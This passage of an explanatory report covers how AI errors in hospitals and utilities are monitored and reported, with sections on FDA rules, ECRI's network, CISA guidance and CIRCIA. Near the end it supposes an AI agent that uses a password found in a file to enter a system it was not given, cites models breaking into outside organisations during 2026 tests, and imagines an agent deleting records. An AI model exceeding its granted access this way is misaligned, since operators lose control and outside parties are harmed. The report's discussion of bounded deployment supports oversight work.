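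For example, a company might get permission to use scans from new hospitals to retrain a tool that detects pneumonia, as long as the tool still finds at least 95 percent of cases in a fixed test set. The company could not use that permission to make the tool detect lung cancer too. This is harder for a vendor that builds a device on another developer's language model, because that developer decides when the model changes. The vendor would need a contract that requires the developer to keep the old version running until the new one has passed the tests in the plan.

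Exempt software has no such plan. Its vendor can replace the model without telling the FDA, which leaves only the hospital to check the new one.

### Testing and monitoring in the hospital

The Joint Commission, a non-profit body that accredits most US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, bias, staff training and confidential reports of safety problems. It is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it and keep its accreditation. The two organisations said playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow.

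The guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors how they validated a tool, what its known limits are, and whether the patients in the test data resemble the hospital's own. After the tool goes live, the hospital should keep checking its results and watch for changes. Tools close to treatment decisions deserve the most attention. The advice is sensible but omits numbers, such as how many cases to check and what error rate should make a hospital switch the tool off.

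Hospitals can apply the arithmetic from Utah to AI-written discharge summaries. A hospital that checks 300 summaries before launch and finds no serious omission can estimate that the rate of such omissions is below about 1 percent. If it then checks 20 a week, a bad update that spoils one summary in 20 would have about a 36 percent chance of getting through the first week's check, even though the hospital would check over 1,000 summaries in a year. The chance of missing the problem falls below 5 percent after three weeks, by which time a hospital that discharges 60 patients a day would have sent out about 60 faulty summaries. It would do better to check a large batch straight after each update and fewer between updates, which is possible only if the vendor announces its updates.

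A hospital should test the product it will use rather than rely on the score of the model inside it. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) reports that a clinical assistant scored 0.68 on the hard questions of HealthBench, a set of test conversations from OpenAI, while GPT-5 alone scored 0.40 to 0.46. The assistant searches the medical literature before it answers, so its score reflects the search as well as the model. A fault in the search could make the answers much worse even if the model had not changed.

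### Two studies of language models in use

One of the largest studies so far, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by the Penda Health chain. Some clinicians had an AI assistant and others did not. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes, and the clinician decided what to do. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

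Those are relative reductions. The raters judged written records, so part of the gain could be better note-taking. The study found no clear difference in patient outcomes, and OpenAI staff took part in it. Still, this is much better evidence than an exam score, because the clinicians were treating real patients and could ignore the tool. Many ignored its warnings at first, and Penda had to coach them.

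Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA Health to use one of two commercial AI note-writing tools or to work as usual. Over two months, doctors with Nabla's tool cut the time they spent on each note by about 9.5 percent compared with the control group. Microsoft's tool made no clear difference. Doctors who used either tool reported occasional inaccuracies that mattered clinically.

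The two products do the same job but gave different results in the same hospitals, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the other. The trial was also designed to measure time rather than detect rare errors. If one note in 5,000 contained an error that could seriously hurt someone, a hospital would need to check about 15,000 notes carefully to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such error.

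## How AI errors in hospitals are reported

A single hospital is unlikely to find an error that occurs once in 5,000 notes, but hospitals across a whole country will encounter it every day. They could identify the fault if everyone who noticed it reported it to the same organisation. In the US, a report can take at least six routes, most of them older than language models, and an AI error may not fit any of the mandatory ones.

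Suppose a patient tells a doctor, "No allergies, apart from penicillin." An AI note-writing tool records "no known allergies", and the doctor signs the note. A colleague later prescribes a penicillin, but a nurse who remembers the patient stops the dose. Because the patient is unharmed and the tool is probably not a medical device, no federal rule requires anyone to report the error.

| Route in the US | When it applies | Deadline | Who learns of the error |
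|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's incident system | Hospital policy, usually any error or near miss | Varies by hospital | The hospital's safety staff |
| Patient safety organization | Voluntary | None | The organization, under legal privilege |
| Hospital's device report | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | 10 working days | The manufacturer, and also the FDA after a death |
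| Manufacturer's device report | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection | The FDA, and the public through its database |
| ECRI's network | Voluntary, for any suspected AI error or near miss | None | ECRI, and others if it finds a hazard |
| Vendor's support desk | Whatever the contract requires | Whatever the contract requires | The vendor, and perhaps the developer |

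### From the ward to the safety office

The nurse would normally start with the hospital's own incident form. Safety staff read it, judge how serious the event was, and decide whether to investigate or report it outside the hospital. If the form has boxes for "medication" and "documentation" but none for AI, the staff may blame the error on a careless doctor.

American Nurse advises nurses to stop using a device that fails, remove it and label it with the problem. This preserves the evidence for a device such as a pump, but staff can't tag a language model, which keeps writing other patients' notes and may change the following week. The closest equivalent is to save the consultation recording, the draft, the signed note, the time and the model version. Staff have to do this quickly because some tools delete recordings within days.

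Many errors are never reported. TechNation explains that clinicians find it hard to leave a patient to fill in a form. According to TechTarget, ECRI blames underreporting on complicated systems and on workplaces where staff don't feel safe raising concerns. Reporting an AI tool's error in a note is also awkward for a nurse, because it means reporting the doctor who signed the note and is responsible for it. Hospitals often fail to record even serious harm. In 2025 the US health department's inspector general found that they had missed half of the harm events among hospitalised Medicare patients.

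### Patient safety organizations

Hospitals are more willing to examine their mistakes if a patient's lawyer can't use the results against them. A 2005 federal law therefore created patient safety organizations, which collect reports from many hospitals and look for patterns. Material that a hospital prepares for such an organization, and the organization's analysis, are confidential and mostly inadmissible in court. There are exceptions, including for some criminal cases. These protections don't cover the medical record, so the patient's lawyer could obtain the note with the wrong allergy entry, but not the hospital's discussion of how the error got there. A hospital also can't avoid a mandatory report by sending the same facts to a patient safety organization.

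The privilege makes it harder to warn others. If the FDA regulates a product, a hospital may share protected details about it with the agency and the manufacturer. This permission doesn't cover most note-writing tools, so their vendors might get only an anonymised account unless everyone identified in the report agrees to fuller disclosure or the hospital sends the bare facts separately.

### Device reports to the FDA

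If the tool is a medical device, hospitals and manufacturers have legal duties to report. If the nurse had not stopped the dose and the patient had suffered a severe reaction, the hospital would have had 10 working days to tell the manufacturer, which would then have had 30 days to tell the FDA. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* page explains that staff and patients may also report directly through MedWatch, the agency's voluntary programme.

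After a near miss, the manufacturer must report a malfunction that would probably cause serious injury if it happened again, but the hospital has no duty to tell the manufacturer about it.

These reports go into a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app, accounted for 594 of them. The reports often lacked basic facts, and did so more often than reports about other devices.

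| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% (65% by the study's own counts) | 43% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The reports' categories could also mislead. Two reports listed a death, but in both cases the family had said the glucose monitor was not to blame. Another listed an injury after a heart scan analysis wrongly found no problem, but the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst. Some reports of a malfunctioning glucose monitor came from users who had made a mistake, such as using expired test strips.

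For *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that contain AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the reported problem in 108 of them, or 25 percent. Another 148 contained too little information to tell whether AI had contributed.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found MAUDE reports for only 52 of 903 AI devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903, and 29 of those had no matching report. The researchers matched reports by product and company name, so they may have missed some, but MAUDE clearly isn't the main way that faults in AI devices come to light. Adding safety notices from 18 European countries raised the number of devices with a report or notice to 77, and for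 18 of these at least one report or notice was coded "insufficient information".

Both sets of findings concern older kinds of AI. By mid-2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Hospitals have been using language models widely, but there has therefore been almost no reason to record those models' failures in the main federal database of device failures.

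### The vendor and the developer

The hospital's technology staff will probably call the vendor first, because the vendor can fix the tool. The vendor can also search its logs for the same mistake at other hospitals and count how many notes the tool wrote without that mistake. If the fault seems to be in the underlying model, the vendor can raise it with the model's developer.

The vendor may prefer to call the problem a user error, and it need not tell its other customers about it unless their contracts say so. Besides access to the vendor's records, a hospital can ask for a contract requiring the vendor to answer safety reports within a fixed time and pass on warnings about faults found elsewhere. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association wants doctors, developers and health care organisations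 each to answer for their own part in clinical AI. This division of responsibility would be hard to apply to the penicillin note without a record of what the tool wrote and what the doctor changed.

### ECRI opens its network to AI errors

ECRI is a US non-profit that tests medical devices and investigates problems with them. It has run a Problem Reporting Network for devices since the early 1970s, and on 25 August it extended the network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI (ECRI, 2026). The network accepts reports even if the tool isn't a medical device, the patient wasn't harmed, or the reporter hasn't proved that AI was the cause, so the nurse in the penicillin case could use it.

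ECRI invites free, confidential reports from clinicians, hospitals and other health care providers. They can report a wrong output, unsafe behaviour or a suspected error, even one that staff caught in time. Clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they believe there is a hazard, they notify the manufacturer and encourage it to correct the fault, according to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem* page. ECRI then adds the report to its databases and may publish an alert. It also sends hazard reports to health care providers and regulators.

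When ECRI announced the extension, it did not list the details it collects. An older ECRI form, *Report a Device Problem*, has a date field and a box for describing the problem. Nurses can write a free description quickly, but few would think to include the model's version, and many couldn't find it. ECRI's investigators would then have to ask the hospital or the vendor for it, possibly after an update had replaced that version.

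ECRI promises to keep reports to the network confidential, but that promise is weaker protection than legal privilege. ECRI and its subsidiary, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, also run a patient safety organization with more than 8 million reports. A hospital worried about a lawsuit might send its full analysis to that organization and a shorter account of the tool's behaviour to the network.

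ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, said on 18 November that reports about AI had started to arrive, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Neither the number of reports nor any findings from them seem to be public yet.

A survey ECRI published with the August announcement suggests why reported numbers may stay low. Of 124 respondents, 31 percent had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to estimate how common errors are. But most respondents were responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, and if a third of them can't tell whether their AI has made a mistake, busy ward staff are unlikely to do better. Respondents most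 often encountered note-writing tools, which device reports mostly don't cover.

On 3 December, ECRI (2026) announced that it had also won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that a group of hospitals will supply more than 12 months of data for public dashboards, and that recruitment runs until March 2027. If data collection starts after that, a full year of results would arrive in spring 2028 at the earliest. The project should find problems that nobody reports, because it measures performance directly. However, it covers medical devices, so the network remains the better route for reporting a faulty note-writing tool.

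### Why language-model errors escape

Staff who catch an AI error usually correct it and carry on. The correction protects the patient but also removes the most obvious sign that anything went wrong. Babic and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which doctors find an AI tool so unhelpful that they ignore it. The problem then goes unreported because nobody thinks of the tool as malfunctioning.

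In this hypothetical example, a fault spoils one in every 200 discharge summaries at 100 hospitals that each discharge 60 patients a day.

| Step | Faulty summaries per day |
|---|---|
| The tool writes 6,000 summaries | 30 |
| Staff notice a third of the faulty ones | 10 |
| They suspect the AI tool in a fifth of those cases | 2 |
| They file an internal report in half of those | 1 |
| Their hospital forwards one report in ten to ECRI | 0.1 |

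ECRI would receive its fifth report after about 50 days, by which time the hospitals would have sent out 1,500 faulty summaries. A typical hospital would see one internal report every 100 days and have little reason to suspect a pattern.

ECRI may not find the fault even with five reports if nobody recorded the model version. Three of the hospitals might use one vendor's product and two might use another's, with both products built on the same model. The reports would then look like unrelated complaints about two products. A device report without the model version would have the same weakness.

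Some faults can't be detected from any single report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80 percent chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The prediction is badly wrong for the group, but no individual result proves it, since one in five patients with an 80 percent chance should be healthy. A language model might omit follow-up appointments a little more often for patients who speak through an interpreter. Each omission would look like an ordinary slip, and the hospital would discover the difference only by comparing these patients with the others.

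In August the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would be a poor trade if monitoring meant waiting for reports like those in MAUDE. Regular measurement in hospitals would make it much more reasonable.

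The paper also asks about "foundation model device master files", as Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes. A master file lets one company give the FDA confidential information that another company's application can refer to. A developer could use one to describe its model and updates without revealing them to every vendor, which might help the agency connect faults in different products. The paper is not guidance and changes no rules. It drew hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

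### Reporting in the UK

In England, staff record errors in the systems of their NHS trust, the organisation that runs their hospital. These systems feed a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events, which accepts near misses whether or not a device was involved. The penicillin case would therefore have a route to a national database that US hospitals lack. Staff would still have to recognise and record the AI tool's part in it.

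Staff and patients can report device problems to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) through its Yellow Card scheme. Manufacturers have a legal duty to report. Since June 2025, those supplying Great Britain have had 15 days to report most serious cases, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. The duty includes events that might have led to serious harm, so it could cover the penicillin note if the manufacturer heard about it.

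Britain's rules are more likely than the American ones to apply to note-writing tools. NHS England's 2025 guidance says that tools which use generative AI to summarise consultations probably count as medical devices. One of the largest gaps in the US system is therefore smaller in Britain, at least on paper.

The MHRA has not decided how to regulate AI that changes after it goes on sale. It is testing approaches with companies in its AI Airlock programme, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules. The commission has asked how to keep AI safe as it changes in use, and how to divide responsibility among manufacturers, hospitals and staff.

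A count of NHS IT incidents reported in the British press does not identify AI errors, though it could easily be mistaken for a measure of AI failures. *Digital resilience offers antidote to NHS IT outages* (Leah) explains that NHS England and five large trusts logged 274,620 IT incidents in 2025. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, obtained the figure through freedom of information requests. Robinson's (2026) headline in *Digital Disruption* refers to 274,000 annual NHS "outages", but an IT incident may be far smaller than an outage.

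The word "device" is confusing in another set of figures. Salivio (2026), in *Most NHS trusts lack digital experience monitoring*, reports more than 1.1 million device-related incidents in a year. A freedom of information reply from one trust, DBTH's *FOI 66 2026 Final* (2026), shows that this kind of request concerned PCs, laptops and tablets that staff had reported to the IT service desk. Salivio also reports that 28 percent of trusts could not say how many IT outages they had suffered. Trusts that can't count outages will also struggle to count wrong sentences in notes.

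### Compulsory or confidential

A duty to report would probably produce more reports. In the invented example, requiring hospitals to forward every internal report of an AI error would give ECRI one report a day, ten times as many as under the voluntary scheme. Some staff might stop filing internal reports for fear of the consequences, but filing would have to fall by 90 percent to cancel the gain. Even with a duty, though, the number of reports may stay low. Manufacturers already have to report to the FDA, and Babic and colleagues still found an average of only 67 reports a year about AI devices.

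Confidential schemes are better at getting people to describe their own mistakes. The most useful account of the penicillin case would come from the doctor, who could explain that the tool's notes had been right for months and that reading them closely had come to seem pointless. Few doctors would write this in a report that a regulator or an employer could use against them. Besides secrecy, aviation's confidential system offers pilots some protection from penalties, which ECRI has no power to offer doctors.

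Neither voluntary nor mandatory reporting gives a fair sample. Voluntary reports come disproportionately from hospitals with enough safety staff to write them, while mandatory reporting can make conscientious companies look dangerous because they report more. Babic and colleagues raise this possibility for the two products that dominate their data. To compare tools, an investigator needs to know how often hospitals use each one, and vendors are best placed to supply that number.

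The FDA can order a recall of a dangerous device, while ECRI can only warn people and urge the manufacturer to act. For a note-writing tool that is not a device, the quickest remedy is for the hospital to switch it off. Schabacker advises hospitals to decide, before they introduce a tool, who has the authority to intervene. Otherwise a nurse who spots a dangerous fault at night may find nobody willing to suspend the tool until morning.

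A confidential scheme can still share reports with a regulator. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices gives the FDA access to anonymous reports of medication errors under a contract described in MyChesCo's *ISMP Awarded FDA Contract to Strengthen Medication Safety Surveillance*. ECRI could share reports of AI errors in the same way, withholding the names of the nurse and the hospital.

Reporting duties make more sense for vendors, which have the logs and know when a model changes. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers of AI devices report major updates and changes in use every three months. A similar rule for note-writing tools could also require vendors to report the number of notes written and the number of confirmed errors for each model version. Congress would probably have to pass such a rule, because the FDA's authority over software covers only medical devices.

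## Electricity and water: guidance on AI and duties to report

A US power company must report a large blackout to the federal government within an hour, whatever caused it, so a blackout that began with a faulty AI tool would at least leave an official record. Water companies have fewer reporting duties, mostly about water quality rather than the computers that help treat the water. Both kinds of utility have detailed official advice on using AI safely, but following it is voluntary.

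### Where the models sit

Engineers often describe a utility's computers as a stack of levels, known as the Purdue model. Sensors and valves are at level 0, and the controllers that run them are at level 1. Level 2 has the screens staff use to supervise one process, level 3 has the systems that cover a whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are the office networks. CISA wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with other agencies from the US and six allied countries. It places older predictive models mostly on levels 0 to 3 and language models on levels 4 and 5.

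A controller (level 1) might run a small model that recognises an unusual vibration, while a language model in the office (level 4) drafts the maintenance schedule, compares plans for a new substation or summarises a manual. The office model can still affect equipment through the people who act on its output. For example, an engineer might ask it for controller code and load the result onto a controller. AI can also feed recommendations into the supervisory systems at level 3, where an operator reads them beside live data.

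Very few frontier models appear to control equipment directly. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that nobody described a safety-critical application even in unapproved AI use at Australian utilities. But vendors may introduce direct control before operators do. CISA and its partners report that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection, and they expect devices whose AI can change how equipment is controlled. A utility could acquire such a feature by replacing a worn-out controller.

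### A wrong number on its way to a pump

Suppose a water plant switches to a different reservoir, and an operator asks an AI assistant on the office network how much chlorine to add. The assistant misreads a laboratory sheet and answers 0.2 milligrams per litre instead of 2.0. The assistant has no connection to the plant, so the number can reach the dosing pump only if the operator types it into the control screen.

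An experienced operator would probably notice that the dose is a tenth of the usual one. If the operator misses it, the control software may reject the dose, but only if someone has set a permitted range, such as 1 to 4 milligrams. If the software accepts it, the pump slows within seconds, but the change takes longer to reach the town because treated water first passes through a tank.

The tank gives staff some time. If impurities use up 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, and the tank mixes well and holds four hours' flow, the chlorine in the water leaving it would fall from 1 milligram per litre to 0.5 in about 80 minutes. It would reach 0.2, the federal minimum for water entering the pipes from a surface source, after about two hours and 20 minutes. An analyser that sounds an alarm at 0.5 would give the operator roughly an hour to find the mistake. If nobody responds, an automatic cut-off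 can stop the flow while the town draws on water stored elsewhere.

Small plants may have fewer of these barriers. Federal rules let plants that serve 3,300 people or fewer test the chlorine one to four times a day instead of measuring it continuously, so a low dose could go unnoticed for many hours.

The barriers also weaken if the plant uses the same model for several jobs. The model that suggested the dose might also have written the code that checks the permitted range, and might sort the alarms. If each of three checks misses one error in 10, and they fail independently, one wrong number in 1,000 gets past all three, but this rises to one in 100 if two of the checks always fail together.

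Electricity has no equivalent of the tank, and a circuit breaker opens in a fraction of a second, so most of the checks on a bad switching recommendation have to come before anyone gives the command. Afterwards, protective relays can automatically disconnect overloaded equipment, such as a transformer, to prevent damage, but the customers it supplies may lose power.

### What CISA and its partners advise

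The agencies advise utilities to consider whether a job needs AI at all, since an established technology may do it more simply. In their example, an invented utility wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, it decides that the tool must cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent, with false alarms rare enough that operators don't tire of them. Setting these targets before the purchase makes it easier to reject the tool later if it falls short.

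Their strongest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, citing unreliability and invented answers. They also recommend sending data out of the plant to the AI system, so that the AI never needs a standing connection into the plant. In the chlorine example, the assistant had no such connection, so its mistake still had to pass an operator.

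According to the guidance, utilities should get vendors to promise to disclose what AI a product contains and where the model runs, to let the operator switch AI features off, and to warn customers if they learn that the AI can give improper advice. The promise to warn would fill part of the gap that hospitals face when a vendor knows of a fault and has no duty to tell its other customers. A large utility can probably insist on this promise, but a town with one water plant may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

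No agency certifies that a utility has followed the advice, so an operator would have to assemble its own proof. This table lists evidence it could use.

| What the agencies advise | What an operator could show an outsider |
|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of AI components | A list naming the model in each product and where it runs, confirmed by the vendor |
| Test away from the live plant | Results from a test system, including the cases the tool got wrong |
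| Involve people in important decisions | A log of recommendations and of who accepted or rejected each one |
| Set a level of performance below which the plant stops using AI | The written threshold, and what happened the last time the tool fell below it |
| Plan how to bypass the AI | The timed record of a drill in which staff ran the plant without it |

If the decision log shows that operators accepted all 3,000 recommendations last year, they may have stopped reading them. A utility could test this by including a few deliberately wrong recommendations in training exercises and counting how many its staff reject.

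Some of the evidence may be impossible to get. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office computing, that auditors may struggle to trace an AI decision, and that it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial use. A utility can log a language model's input and its recommendation, but the log won't establish why the model made that recommendation.

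The guidance says that everything done under it is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards, is working on similar guidance. In April, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a "profile" that would adapt NIST's general AI framework to critical infrastructure. The profile would suggest practices to operators and help them state their requirements to developers and suppliers. NIST's framework is also voluntary, and the two-page outline gives no date for a draft.

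The outline does point to a real difficulty with language models. Sheh and Stanley list "deterministic behavior" among the needs of critical infrastructure, meaning the same input should always produce the same result. CISA and its partners note that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same question can get different answers. A utility could reconcile the two by letting the model suggest actions and having ordinary software block any that fall outside fixed limits, such as the permitted range for chlorine.

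### What it costs to limit an AI system

Several agencies advise, in effect, limiting an AI system's authority and keeping its actions observable and their effects reversible. Thapa and colleagues call this "bounded deployment". The system gets only the permissions it needs, works behind barriers that contain its mistakes, and waits for human approval at set points. Staff can also restore the previous state. CISA (2026) and five partner agencies published separate guidance on AI agents in May. According to CDO Magazine, it recommends limiting the AI agents' access to critical infrastructure and starting with low-risk tasks.

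Limiting an AI assistant to proposing changes takes staff time, because someone must review each proposal. If the assistant proposes 150 changes a day and each needs four minutes of review, the reviews take 10 hours, which is longer than one person's shift. Reviewers who spend 30 seconds on each can finish in 75 minutes, but they will miss many errors. The utility might do better to let the assistant make trivial changes without review, such as rescheduling a routine inspection by a day, so that reviewers can concentrate on changes that affect equipment.

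Some decisions also have to be made too quickly for a human to approve them. Utilities already use relays and other simple automation for decisions that must be made within seconds, and engineers can test those devices far more thoroughly than a language model, so the need for speed is a weaker argument for giving AI control than it sounds.

Observing an AI system requires logs, storage and people to read the logs. The agencies recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of staff. This takes few resources and would help in any later dispute about what an agent did. But collecting plant data in one place creates a security risk, since an attacker who steals it learns how the plant works.

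Reversibility is the hardest of the three to achieve with physical equipment. Staff can quickly restore an old setting, but they can't recall under-treated water that has reached people's homes or undo the hours a dialysis clinic spent on its generator. In practice, a utility makes an AI system reversible by keeping the old method ready and retaining people who can use it. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Shifts spent practising manual operation cost money, and a manager who has bought AI to save labour will be tempted to cut them first.

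### Electricity: binding standards and short deadlines

Reliability standards for the high-voltage grid are legally binding. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Companies that break them can face penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day. The standards cover large power stations and transmission lines and mostly leave local distribution to the states.

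NERC's security standards already restrict how a utility can use a frontier model, though they were written for other software. They cover computers whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. For the more important of these, a company must record the approved configuration and authorise any change to it. A company could hardly do this for a model that the developer updates without notice. The standards might cover an assistant that sorts alarms during a storm, because hiding an alarm can affect the grid within minutes, but they would not cover one that plans next month's maintenance.

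Two sets of reporting duties apply, one under NERC's standards and one to the Department of Energy. The table lists their main triggers, followed by water utilities' duties for comparison.

| Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric utility | Uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts or more for at least 15 minutes, or a cyber event that interrupts operations | 1 hour | Department of Energy |
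| Electric utility | More than 50,000 customers without power for an hour or more | 6 hours | Department of Energy |
| Grid company | A control centre loses all monitoring or control for 30 minutes | 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later | NERC and others named in the company's plan |
| Grid company | A cyber incident compromises or disrupts important grid computers | 1 hour after the company decides it is reportable | The electricity sector's information-sharing centre and CISA |
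| Drinking water plant using surface water | Chlorine entering the pipes falls below 0.2 milligrams per litre | End of the next business day | The state |
| Drinking water system | A failure of treatment that could quickly make people ill | 24 hours | Customers and the state |
| Wastewater plant | A breach of its permit that may endanger health or the environment | 24 hours, then in writing within 5 days | The state or the Environmental Protection Agency |

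The first three duties depend on how much harm the failure does. If an AI tool's bad advice led to the loss of 300 megawatts, about the average demand of 250,000 US homes, the company would have to report the loss to the Department of Energy within an hour, even if nobody yet suspected the tool. The department might not learn that the tool was involved, since that would depend on what the company found out and chose to report.

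If the same advice cut off only 40,000 homes for three hours, the federal government would not require a report, because the outage, at about 50 megawatts, would be below both the megawatt and the customer thresholds. A state regulator might still require one. There is also no federal duty to report a wrong recommendation that a control room operator rejects.

The fourth duty is closer to cybersecurity. NERC defines a cyber security incident as a malicious act or suspicious event, so a company might have to report strange behaviour by an AI agent while it still looked like an intrusion. Once investigators had traced the behaviour to a software fault, it would probably no longer meet the definition.

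Reporting can also delay repairs. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that works with utilities, describes in *CIRCIA Harmonization* how a single cyber incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The people who know most about the failure may spend the first hours writing these reports.

### Water: mostly advice

US drinking water law has strict rules about contamination but few about computers. In the chlorine example, the plant would have to tell the state by the end of the next business day if the level fell below 0.2 milligrams per liter. If the operator corrected the dose when the alarm sounded at 0.5, the plant would not have to report anything, and other plants with the same assistant would not learn that it misreads laboratory sheets.

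A failure that left the water clean would also go unreported. For example, an AI agent might delete a month of maintenance records, or a plant might lose its control screens for a day while staff ran the pumps by hand. A grid company, by contrast, would have to report losing its control centre for 30 minutes.

Since 2018, federal law has required water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their computers, and to prepare an emergency plan. They must repeat both every five years. But they send the Environmental Protection Agency only a statement that they have done so, so the agency doesn't routinely see whether an assessment mentions AI. Most of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems are too small for this requirement to apply.

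The agency tried to go further in 2023, when it told states to check cybersecurity during their routine inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry associations challenged the instruction in court, and the agency withdrew it that October.

Voluntary advice therefore matters more in water than in electricity, and it at least reaches utilities quickly. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed the joint guidance on AI to the water sector the day after the guidance was published. But the guidance is 25 pages long and assumes that a utility has cybersecurity staff, AI specialists and a test system. A plant with three employees has none of these. It would benefit more from a single page of advice to keep AI off the control network, set limits on every dose and practise running the plant by hand.

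### CIRCIA and the missing attacker

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) could make up for some of the weakness in the water sector. Congress passed it in 2022 so that CISA could see attacks across all critical sectors. Covered organisations would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

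These duties are not yet in force because CISA has not issued the final rule. It published a proposal in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. A lapse in funding for its parent department then delayed the public meetings planned for spring 2026, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. CISA held the meetings in June and aimed to finish the rule in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

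Until the rule takes effect, CISA can require reports only from federal civilian agencies and invites everyone else to report voluntarily. (Grid companies' notices also reach it, but under NERC's standards.)

The proposal would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, including most companies above a certain size and smaller ones that meet a test for their sector. A water system meets the test if it serves more than 3,300 people, so a plant that has no federal duty to report a cyberattack today would have to report one within 72 hours. The proposal would also cover electric utilities that already report cyber incidents under the grid's rules.

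The final rule may be narrower. Many commenters on the proposal asked for a smaller scope and less paperwork. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) took the June meetings as a sign of how CISA might settle the disputed points. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said that officials gave "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule around existing duties (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). However, the text sent to the White House is not public, and the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* describes the extent of the changes as unclear.

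An AI failure without an attacker would probably not count as a cyber incident under the proposal, which defines one as something that actually jeopardises a computer system, or the information on it, "without lawful authority". The chlorine assistant was authorised to be on the office network, as was the operator to enter the dose. The same reasoning excludes an outage at the developer, unless an attack caused it.

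Agents are a harder case. If a utility gives an agent an account that can delete records, and the agent deletes the wrong ones, it has used authority that the utility granted. If the agent finds a password in a file and uses it to enter a system it was not given access to, a lawyer could argue that it acted without authority, even though no person meant any harm. The models that broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026 are the clearest example of acting without authority, since those organisations had authorised nothing. A utility that suffered such an intrusion would probably have to report it if the effects were serious.

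The law also leaves out incidents that threatened a system without harming it. This keeps the number of reports manageable, but CIRCIA would produce few reports of near misses of any kind.

A company that chose to report an AI failure anyway would find the form a poor fit. On 9 November, CISA introduced a more detailed version with questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. According to Mascellino, it also describes what happened in the terms of ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. Both changes should help CISA link attacks on different companies, but bad advice from an AI assistant involves none of those methods. CISA could add a question about whether an AI system was involved, and which model, though an operator that didn't know its supplier used AI would still answer no.

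### Britain counts effects, Australia unauthorised acts

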